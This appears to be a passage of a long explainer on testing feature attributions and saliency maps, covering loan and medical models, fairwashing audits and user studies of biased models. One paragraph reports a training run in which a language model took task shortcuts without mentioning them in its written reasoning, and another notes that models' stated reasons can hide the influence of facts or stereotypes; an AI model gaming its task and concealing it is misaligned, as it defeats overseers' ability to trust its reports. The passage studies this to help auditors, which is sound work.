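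The same thing happens in more realistic models. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated a refused applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Her missed payments were the leading reason for her refusal when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. The leading reason became her use of credit when the comparison was with successful applicants whose payment histories were more like hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average.

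*The Explanation Game*, a 2019 paper on Shapley values, argues that the person who wants the explanation should choose the comparison group, because each comparison answers a different question. A comparison within group Y reasonably explains why this applicant scored below her neighbours. For a fairness review, it is the worst choice in the table because it subtracts most of the disadvantage the review is meant to detect. A bank could easily make that choice unintentionally by comparing applicants with "customers like you".

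### Correct numbers and an unanswered question

Every number in these charts is correct, but none of them shows whether the model is fair, because an applicant's chart can be the same whether or not the model scores one group lower on average. Suppose half of each group lived in the favoured district. The overall average would still be 60.5, and the applicant's original chart would still show +12, −12.5 and −10. But the average score would be 60.5 in both groups, instead of 66.5 in X and 54.5 in Y.

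The gap between the groups does not settle the matter either, because people in the favoured district might really be more likely to repay. Attributions cannot show whether they are. LIME and SHAP use the model and the applicants' inputs but not repayment records, so a reviewer needs an outcome test instead.

### How often attributions disagree on real data

The loan model is simple enough for both methods to be exact, yet they disagree about which feature ranks first. Real models add more sources of disagreement. Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. They argue that much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure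 different things, not because of error, and that people should check the settings before treating a disagreement as a fault.

On credit data, LIME and SHAP tend to agree more on which inputs matter than on how to rank them. Pratama and Tseng found that the two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs but only one of their top three. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. The SHAP rankings averaged 100 applicants and the LIME rankings 50, which may explain part of the gap. On German credit records, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that several versions of SHAP had the same top ten inputs, while LIME shared only six of them. In a notice that gives an applicant two or three reasons, the order of the inputs matters more than which ones make the top ten.

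SHAP can also give different explanations for the same decision. Calculating exact Shapley values for a general black box takes too long when there are many inputs, so most versions of SHAP estimate them from random samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and the same people, using a common sample size of 100 comparison records. For one refused applicant in the German data, the top three inputs in the first run were the loan amount, existing credit lines and length of the loan. In the second, they were savings, checking account and credit history. The model predicted this refusal with high confidence. Hwang and colleagues found instability across two credit datasets, a diabetes dataset and an income survey.

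A bank can reduce this random variation. Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, calculates the values exactly, and other researchers have found that larger samples give steadier results. But even without the randomness, the bank still has to choose a comparison group and a way to fill in unknown inputs.

A lender that replaces its model with an equally good one may also change the reasons it gives, even if its decisions stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on 24 datasets, and found that models with matching predictions could still have different attributions, mainly when the models were of different types.

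Recent evidence is scarcer in health care. Hwang and colleagues' diabetes dataset covers only 392 people. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five explanation methods on a model that sorts summaries of medical papers by disease. The words that SHAP and LIME picked out had an average overlap of 0.31, where 1 means identical lists. Agreement was higher for topics with a distinctive vocabulary, such as cancer. Sorting papers is very different from predicting a patient's risk, so a hospital should measure how much the methods disagree on its own model.

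### Questions to ask about a chart

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish attributions. Someone who has to rely on a chart for a loan or a patient can start with fewer questions:

1. Does the chart explain the score, a probability or the final decision?
2. Which people does it compare this person with, and does the leading reason change if the lender or hospital uses another reasonable group?
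3. How does the method fill in unknown inputs? An interventional chart will always show zero for a characteristic that the model does not use, so that zero is no evidence against a proxy.
4. Has anyone split one fact across several inputs? If the bank replaced district with two identical inputs worth 10 points each, each would contribute −5 and neither would stand out. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating credit balance, credit limit and the share of credit used as one item.
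5. Do the leading inputs stay the same when someone reruns the method or tries a second one?

A written summary of an attribution needs checking against the numbers. Pratama and Tseng had a small language model turn attributions into a paragraph for a loan officer. In the case they audited, the paragraph described the applicant's age, income and loan purpose as raising her risk, although the attributions showed all three lowering it. It also left out the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. A program could have caught the three reversed claims by comparing each one with the sign of the matching number. One case can't show how often such errors happen.

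Readers should also be careful about treating a feature's bar as advice. In the kidney simulation by Carriero and colleagues, taking insulin raised a patient's score because it indicated diabetes, so a patient who stopped taking it to lower her score would probably become more ill.

Attributions are most useful when they expose an input that obviously does not belong. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right 94% of the time on test data. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. A problem with home district would be harder to notice because it looks like an ordinary credit factor, so a reader who sees it on a chart should ask what share of each group lives there.

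## Checking that an explanation describes the model

An explanation of a refusal is useful only if it describes the model that made the decision. Researchers test this by changing the model or its data and checking how the explanation changes. They scramble what the model has learned, remove the inputs that the explanation calls important, make small changes that should not matter, or plant a fault that a faithful explanation should reveal. Most published tests use saliency maps, but a lender can run the same checks on the reasons it gives applicants.

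### Scramble what the model has learned

A neural network stores what it has learned in weights, the numbers it applies to its inputs in a series of layers. One way to check an explanation is to replace the weights with random numbers. This makes the model's outputs meaningless, so any explanation of them should change too. In the invented loan model, new weights would change every bar of the applicant's chart. An explanation that stays the same fails the check because it cannot be describing what the model learned.

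Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They scrambled image classifiers one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. The plain gradient map, which shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps, which are coarser and made from the network's last image-processing layer, also changed substantially. But two popular variants, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, gave almost the same maps however many layers they scrambled.

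In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits. The researchers got strikingly similar pictures from an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model. A highlighted outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird" even if the network didn't use it.

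Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its pictures still showed the bird after the researchers had scrambled several layers of the model, but the pattern of positive and negative contributions became unrelated to the original almost at once. A person comparing the pictures by eye could have missed this change, which showed up in the numerical comparison.

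*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency-map methods on 10,675 chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and 14,863 for pneumonia. Every method failed at least one of the paper's four criteria. Five failed the scrambling test on the collapsed-lung images, and two failed it on the pneumonia images.

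The researchers also scored how well each map matched the areas that experts had marked, with 1 as a perfect match. For collapsed lungs, the best map, from a method called XRAI, scored 0.224, while a network trained specifically to outline the problem scored 0.404. A single picture that averaged the marked areas in earlier patients scored 0.142, as good as or better than most of the maps, although it was the same for every patient. XRAI also failed the scrambling test on both datasets, so a hospital that chose a method by how well its maps matched the disease would have picked one that barely depended on what the network had learned.

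Guided Backpropagation, which failed in 2018, passed on both sets of X-rays. Arun and colleagues used a different pass mark, requiring only that the maps from the trained and scrambled networks be less alike than maps of two random patients. The choice of images also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, and Guided Backpropagation passed there too. A method's past results are therefore a poor substitute for running the test on the bank's or hospital's own model and data.

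Newer methods can fail too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of an image classifier, and the maps from one method, SplitLRP, barely changed. Their similarity to the originals was 0.99 to 1.00 on two measures, while a plain gradient map scored between 0.19 and 0.42. Sarpong and Commey ask anyone who publishes attributions to report at least one scrambling test. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model's weights, so the explanation must still be compared with how the model behaves.

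### Remove what the explanation calls important

If an input drove the output, removing it should change the output. The refused applicant in the loan example scored 50. Setting her district to the average raises her score by 10 points, and setting her repayment record to the average raises it by 12.5, which matches her chart. If a chart showed that her length of residence lowered her score, but changing it left the score at 50, the chart would be wrong.

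With images, the tester removes patches in order of importance and records how fast the model's confidence falls. It should fall faster than when the tester removes patches at random. It is hard to decide what to put in place of a removed patch. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared several choices on a model that classifies breast MRI scans. The scores below measure the area under the confidence curve, so a lower score means a faster fall.

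| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches hidden from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| By Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| By HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When the patches were blacked out, the maps did about as well as random choice, probably because a scan with black squares is unlike anything the network has seen, so its confidence collapses wherever the squares are. When the patches were hidden, meaning excluded from the network's calculations, both maps clearly beat chance. A supplier who reports that confidence collapsed without the highlighted area has shown very little unless the report also gives the result for random areas. The MRI model was right only 57% of the time. This does not invalidate the test, because a faithful map should describe a poor model too, but the methods may rank differently on a better model.

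Even saliency maps that pass a test of faithfulness to the model can be less useful for some patients. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, studied 1,345 mammogram images that contained a cancer, using three networks and three kinds of map. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, so it can hide them. Jaheen replaced up to 20% of the breast's pixels with values estimated from their neighbours. In 94% to 99% of images, replacing the most highlighted pixels first lowered the cancer score more than replacing the least highlighted first, so the maps were faithful in that sense. But the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in only 44% of images of dense breasts, compared with 58% of the others.

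To find out whether the maps or the networks were responsible, Jaheen painted over each cancer with the surrounding tissue and did the same to identically shaped areas elsewhere in the breast. The networks' scores depended less on the cancer when the breast was dense. The maps therefore partly reflected a real weakness in the networks, which were also less accurate for patients with dense breasts.

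About half of the Grad-CAM gap reflected differences in the kinds of cancer in each group. Dense breasts more often contained clusters of tiny calcium specks, which every method located less well. The remaining gap, 7.6 cancers in every 100, was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The images were digitised film, so the result needs repeating on modern mammograms. The result is still a good reason to run the removal check separately for each group of patients or applicants. Popoola and Sheppard cite evidence that explanations are systematically worse for demographic minorities, a difference that an average over everyone can hide.

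### Make small changes that should not matter

A lender can test an explanation by raising an applicant's recorded balance from $4,000 to $4,010 and checking whether the reasons given for her estimated chance of repaying change. If the estimate stays the same but the main reason switches from debt to employment, neither reason is much use to her. An explanation can also fail by staying the same when the model's output changes a great deal.

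Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested for both failures using 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain scans. They altered images so slightly that two radiologists who examined 270 pairs of X-rays identified the altered ones less than 45% of the time. They then measured how closely changes in the saliency maps followed changes in the predictions. On the chest X-rays, the best of seven methods reached a correlation of only 0.25 in the sensitivity test and 0.12 in the robustness test. In a prototype from a commercial supplier, the alterations cut the AUC by 8.6% without affecting the saliency map, so a doctor could not have used the map to notice that the tool was failing.

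Leonelli regards this instability as an unavoidable result of approximating a complex model with a simple one, and considers an explanation that varies arbitrarily worse than none. But a faithful explanation has to vary when the model itself treats two nearly identical applicants differently, so the tester needs to record the model's output along with each explanation. Leonelli also objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation. This is true until that person tests the explanation by changing the input it identifies as responsible. If the model's decision then changes, they have evidence about the model itself.

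Retraining a model is a larger change, but it often leaves accuracy almost the same. Arun and colleagues trained the same network design twice on the collapsed-lung images. The similarity between the two sets of maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 depending on the method, compared with 0.976 for the outlines produced by two networks trained to outline the problem. The maps could still be right despite their low similarity, since the two networks may have learned to use different parts of the image. Either way, a hospital cannot rely on a check made before the tool was retrained.

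### Plant a known fault

In the checks above, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, but a tester can know it if she builds a fault into a model on purpose. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a simple version in which the tester adds a white square to the corner of the car pictures and trains a second model on them. The table shows both models' accuracy and how often each map's brightest point fell in that corner for the faulty model.

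| | Test images without the square | Test images with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the normal model | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy of the faulty model | 63.0% | 98.0% |
| Simple saliency map highlights the corner | 56% | 96% |
| Grad-CAM highlights the corner | 92% | 100% |

Anyone who tested only on images with the square would have preferred the faulty model. Both kinds of map exposed the fault and rarely highlighted the corner for the normal model. An explanation method fails this check if it misses the planted cue or highlights the cue in a model that ignores it.

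Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help someone who, unlike the tester in this example, does not know where to look. They planted a spurious cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in networks that assessed hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue switched its answer to the category linked to it more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

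When the researchers used images that contained the tag, the maps usually highlighted it. On hand X-rays, the maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On images without the tag, which may be all that a hospital has, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. None of the methods reliably showed when a model relied on the blur.

The maps also made normal networks look faulty. For dog photographs with a tag, the maps of normal networks scored 0.73 to 0.81 against the ideal map for a faulty network, while those of faulty networks scored 0.71 to 0.88. A highlighted tag was therefore almost no evidence that the network used it. The researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model. The only group that rejected the faulty model had been given a warning about possible false cues and a method that measures how much the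 output depends on a concept the user defines.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score methods and presents a more optimistic view of whether some of them can detect unknown cues. However, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting false cues as a significant challenge for current methods. It reports that sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal signals into more readable parts, have shown promise when the cue is simple but often fail on data unlike the training data.

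Someone who already suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can test for it without an explanation method. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers by looking at cases where the cue is present but the answer linked to it is wrong. Suppose a hospital suspects that its infection model reacts to the name of an antibiotic in a patient's notes. The model predicts infection in 60 (30%) of 200 uninfected patients whose notes name the antibiotic, and in 100 (10%) of 1,000 uninfected patients whose notes do not. Chance would almost never produce so large a difference. But the patients who received the antibiotic may also have had more symptoms, so the hospital should then delete the name from the notes and run the model again. *UNMASK* also uses this kind of comparison to choose which cues to test with edited text.

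### How saliency maps helped expose a shortcut in chest X-rays

The best case for using explanations to find faults comes from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers reported several models that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and found that they depended largely on shortcuts, cues that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease.

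The cause was how researchers had collected the images. The 112,120 X-rays of patients without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, while the 408 of patients with it came mostly from figures in scientific articles and from websites. A model could therefore do well by recognising an image's source. When DeGrave and colleagues tested their models on images from Spanish hospitals, the models lost half of their predictive performance.

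That drop showed that something was wrong, and the saliency maps suggested possible causes. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows that authors had added to published images, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. The researchers then used a second kind of explanation, a pair of networks that learned to redraw a healthy patient's X-ray as a COVID-19 case and vice versa. The networks altered the lungs as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently added or removed side markers.

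They then tested the suspicion by swapping the side markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The marker that was more common among COVID-19 images raised the model's estimate, and the other lowered it. Both effects were larger than the effects of swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, where they tended to appear in COVID-19 images, also raised the estimate.

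The explanations revealed a problem here that a test on outside data alone could not have. DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, worked in both sets of hospitals, so part of the performance that survived the outside test was also undeserved. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* argues that if a false cue accompanies the disease in every population available for testing, accuracy can't distinguish a model that uses the cue from one that uses the disease, because both make the same predictions. Editing an image can distinguish them, because swapping the marker breaks a link that holds in all the real data. But someone has to suspect the marker first, and a saliency map is a good way to find cues to test.

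The maps displayed a side marker in the same way as a diseased lung, so the researchers had to know that the marker was irrelevant to recognise the fault. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that "problems only become clear once you look at many images", so a doctor who saw only one patient's map, with bright lungs, could easily have been reassured. DeGrave thought that the models were rarely or never used clinically, although there was evidence that several hospitals had installed one of them, possibly only for research.

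Some shortcuts also have no location for a map to highlight. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that the contrast and sharpness of a whole X-ray, which depend on the machine and its settings, can serve as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19. Like the blurred backgrounds in the planted-fault study, these properties affect the whole area they cover.

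### Testing a language model's written reasons

When a language model gives reasons for its answer, researchers need to check whether those reasons determined the answer. One way is to change a single fact in the input and see whether the decision changes, then whether the stated reasons mention that fact. Arcuschin and colleagues did this with religion in loan applications.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, applied the same idea to medical questions. They had a second language model rewrite the questions to alter particular facts, such as a symptom, and estimated statistically how much each fact affected the answer. They then compared each fact's effect with the importance given to it in the written reasons. Some of the reasons were misleading about which medical evidence had influenced the answer. On a separate set of questions about social situations, some reasons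 hid the influence of a stereotype.

Researchers can also edit the model's written reasoning and let it continue. Suppose a model writes that a patient's poor kidney function rules out a drug, and researchers change that sentence to say that the kidneys are healthy. If the model still advises against the drug, the sentence may have played no part in its answer, or the model may have used the correct kidney result from the patient's record. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers can change the result in the record too.

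Both methods test only the factors that someone thought to change. They also give little evidence about the next version of the model, because training can change the reasons a model gives without changing its behaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts on a task accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

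That run matters to anyone who reads a model's reasons as evidence, even though it did not involve loans or patients. A bank or hospital should ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised the content of the reasons. If it did, reasons that don't mention race or age are weak evidence that neither affected the decision, and only changing those facts in the input will show whether they did.

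### When the party explaining gains from a clean result

A lender under investigation for discrimination benefits if its explanations show nothing wrong, and so does a company that wants to sell a tool to a hospital. Companies can produce explanations that hide unfairness, so an auditor should not let the company choose the model she examines, the data she uses and the method of explanation.

She first needs access to the deployed model, the version that makes the decisions. To check that she has it, she can collect a random sample of past decisions, run the same data through the model she was given, and compare the results. If the company has given her a different model that disagrees with the deployed one in 5% of cases, a sample of 60 will contain at least one mismatch about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). The two models might differ only for a small group, so she should also draw a separate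 sample from each group she is concerned about. Where possible, she should take the decisions from letters that applicants received, because the company could have altered its own logs.

The access an auditor needs depends on the check. She can remove inputs or make small changes to them if the company lets her submit altered records and returns the outputs and explanations. She needs the model file to scramble the weights, or must watch the company's staff do it. To plant a fault, she needs the training data and code. A company may have good reasons to protect these as trade secrets, but an auditor who could not run a check should report that rather than treat the model as having passed.

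She should also choose her own test data, because the COVID-19 models looked excellent on images from the sources their developers had used. For a loan model, she should recruit enough applicants from every group to compare the groups, and add pairs of records that differ in one fact. She should use several explanation methods, since they often disagree, and fix their settings and comparison groups before seeing any results. Otherwise she, too, could end up reporting the most reassuring result.

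If the company explains its black box with a simpler stand-in model, the auditor can test statistically whether the stand-in makes the black box look fairer than it is. *Washing The Unwashable*, by Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, presents a test that needs only the data of the people who asked for the audit, the black box's decisions about them, and the ability to run the same people's data through the stand-in.

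For each group, let *p* be the share of people whom the black box approves. Let *T* be the share of those approvals that the stand-in repeats, and *F* the share of the black box's refusals that the stand-in turns into approvals. The stand-in then approves

*q* = *T* × *p* + *F* × (1 − *p*)

of the group. If *T* and *F* are the same for groups X and Y, the difference between their approval rates under the stand-in is

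*q*_X − *q*_Y = (*T* − *F*) × (*p*_X − *p*_Y)

An imperfect stand-in therefore understates the gap even when nobody intends to deceive. With *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.1, a gap of 20 percentage points appears as 16. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this effect is unavoidable as long as the black box is unequal, so a smaller gap alone is not a sign of dishonesty.

The warning sign is a stand-in whose mistakes run in opposite directions for the two groups. In this invented example, the black box approves 60% of group X and 40% of group Y:

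| | *T* | *F* | Approved by the stand-in | Agreement with the black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stand-in, group X | 0.90 | 0.10 | 58% | 90% |
| Ordinary stand-in, group Y | 0.90 | 0.10 | 42% | 90% |
| Suspicious stand-in, group X | 0.80 | 0.05 | 50% | 86% |
| Suspicious stand-in, group Y | 0.95 | 0.20 | 50% | 86% |

The suspicious stand-in shows no gap at all, yet it agrees with the black box equally often for both groups. An auditor who checked only the agreement rates would find nothing unusual. The test instead compares four rates for each group, *T*, *F*, 1 − *T* and 1 − *F*, and adds up

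*D* = Σ *c*_X × ln(*c*_X / *c*_Y)

where *c*_X and *c*_Y are the same rate in each group. *D* is 0 for the ordinary stand-in and about 0.23 for the suspicious one. The auditor suspects fairwashing if *D* exceeds a threshold set in advance.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tried this on three public datasets, covering reoffending, income and bank marketing, with four types of black-box model. *D* rose as the stand-ins concealed more of the gap. In one case, halving the visible gap quadrupled *D*.

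The threshold strongly affects how much of a model's gap a stand-in can hide and still pass. For one model with a gap of 21.4 percentage points, a stand-in could show no gap and pass at a threshold of 0.2. At 0.1, a passing stand-in had to show a gap of at least 10.7 points. A still lower threshold would catch more deceptive stand-ins but could also flag honest ones, which rarely make exactly the same errors for both groups.

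The test also covers only equal approval rates between two groups, and only surrogate models that approximate the whole model, so it cannot check the SHAP chart or counterfactual that a single applicant receives. The people who ask for an audit may not resemble other applicants. The auditor also has to know which group each person belongs to, and many lenders do not record this.

An auditor who has all the data for this test also has the black box's decisions for each group, so she can see directly that it approved 60% of one and 40% of the other, whatever the stand-in shows. She should compare these approval rates first, then use the statistical test to decide whether to rely on the company's explanation at all.

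## Testing whether readers of an explanation notice a biased model

A lender can confirm that an explanation matches its model without knowing whether a loan officer who reads it would notice that the model is biased. Software alone cannot determine this. In a small study of biased hate-speech detectors, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found signs that people interpret explanations differently from how automatic scoring evaluates them. Other researchers have built models they knew were biased, shown people explanations of them, and recorded who noticed the bias.

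### Readers react to the inputs an explanation names

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) tested 47 law students on a model for bail decisions, which predicts whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime if released before trial. The paper calls the students domain experts. By their own account, 16 knew bail decisions in depth and 31 had at least some familiarity with them. Asked which facts a model should leave out, the students most often chose race and gender. They most wanted it to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and left out the two facts the students most wanted it to use.

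For the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Shown | Absent | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Shown | Shown | 10% |
| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
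| Third explanation | Left out | Shown | 88% |

All three explanations agreed with the model on 97% to 99% of defendants, so differences in faithfulness cannot account for the result. An explanation can leave out race and still match the model if it uses proxies for race. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations.

The paper reports a 9.8-fold rise in trust from the first row to the last (the rounded percentages give 9.7). The exact multiple means little because, with 41 students in four groups, 9.1% is probably one student out of 11, and a second would have halved the ratio. But the difference between about 10% and at least 70% is too large for one or two students to explain. A more serious limit is that no group judged the model without an explanation, so the study cannot show whether the misleading explanations raised students' trust or merely gave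 them no reason to lower it.

Six other students could question the model, for example by asking how it made predictions for defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. That is encouraging, but six people are too few to show that questioning a model helps readers notice its bias.

The students' written reasons confirm that they mostly looked for race and gender. This works only if the explanation includes them. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested what happens when it includes a proxy instead. They asked 350 crowd workers to judge whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with advice from a model biased against women. One version of the model used gender, and the other used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Some participants saw only the model's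 prediction, while others also saw a bar chart of feature attributions.

In the gender version, the chart led people to rate the model 0.89 points less fair, and more of them gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it. The chart had no significant effect on either measure in the university version.

### Noticing a bias and correcting it

Goyal and colleagues also recorded participants' decisions. Each participant first judged five women and five men, and the model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time. The chart lowered the share of women whom participants accepted by 13 percentage points with the gender version and by 7 points with the university version. It did not significantly change the share of men they accepted. People who saw gender on the chart were more likely to call the model unfair, but also more likely to follow it in rejecting women.

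The chart also raised participants' estimated accuracy, by 4 points with gender and 2 with university. Because the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid less often, following the biased model tended to improve accuracy. A lender that judged the chart by accuracy alone would have considered it a success.

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% threshold used in the US as a warning sign of discrimination. Some people with the university version also learned which colleges mostly women attend. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. Among those who had the university chart, learning about both the bias and the colleges raised the share of women accepted by 10 percentage points. Without the chart, people given the same information rated the model less fair but did not significantly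 change their decisions.

Goyal and colleagues found no significant difference between the decisions of people who had both a chart and a warning and those of people who had neither, which weakens the case for giving readers both. The warning seems mainly to have undone the harm from the chart. The warning also always came in the second round, so practice may explain part of the change. Other limits are that the researchers invented the applicants' gender and university, and that they counted a "neutral" answer as agreement with the model. In every condition, though, people's decisions were fairer than the model's.

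A chart can also show the model's bias directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 lay people decided whether to grant parole. Each made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice from a simulated AI system, and 32 with advice plus a chart of how far the system favoured one ethnic group and which inputs contributed. The gap between each person's accuracy for Black and white candidates, whichever group it favoured, averaged 26.6 points alone, 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with the chart. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

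Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer, but this is undermined by the rounds having different numbers of decisions, because chance tends to produce larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone with no bias who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Chance could therefore account for the whole fall in the gap. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant problem, but the result needs repeating with rounds of equal length. They also fixed the advice to be right half the time for each group and filled the charts with random numbers, so participants never worked with a real model.

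### Clear charts and crowded ones

The design of a chart affects whether people notice the bias it shows. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied this with 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Their loan model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In one test it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Participants saw seven cases, one of which showed, side by side, a man and a woman who differed only in sex and got different decisions.

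In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six kinds of chart. The researchers scored how well participants understood the decisions, how biased they thought the model was, and how much they trusted it.

| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP, as stacked arrows | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP, as a single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
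| ELI5, a coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus plots, which vary one input at a time | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The first four state how much each input contributed and in which direction, while readers of the last two have to work it out. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, although the correlation was modest (−0.28, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). Perceived bias explained almost all of it. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust:

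0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63

Once the researchers accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant link with trust. People distrusted the model because they understood that it treated women worse, which is the right response.

Three experiments then tested whether a different chart or model would change these scores. The table gives each effect in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

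| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| State each input's contribution on the ceteris-paribus plots | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Use a crowded chart with extra plots instead of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The second row is reassuring because people trusted the model more when it was more trustworthy. The third row shows false assurance. People trusted the same biased model more because the chart was busier, even though their understanding of its decisions barely changed. The effect is small, and every chart listed sex as an input. A chart that listed only a proxy for sex would give readers less to notice.

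Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, examined the effect of extra detail further. They built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, the test US lawyers must pass, and that everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. The two methods differ only on Black men, so most of the Black men the model predicted would fail must have passed.

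The researchers assigned 83 crowd workers to three groups. Each person judged whether eight candidates would pass.

- The baseline group of 28 saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model.
- A second group of 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy.
- The last group of 28 saw all of this, plus graphs of where the candidate stood on each measure and the real exam results of three similar candidates.

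Everything on the screen was correct, but none of the additions showed that the model used only race and gender. The group with the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. It also over-relied on the model more, following 89.3% of its wrong predictions, compared with 75.3%. Its members gave higher trust ratings than the baseline group (25.3 against 16.8) and were more satisfied with the explanation than either other group.

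The model failed every Black man, yet only 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group, who had the least to distract them, mentioned problems with race or gender in their written answers. Fewer did so in each of the other two groups. Across all three groups, only three people partly identified the inputs that mattered, and nobody identified them fully. One participant, a law student, called the model unfair because test scores and class rank are imperfect predictors, although the model used neither.

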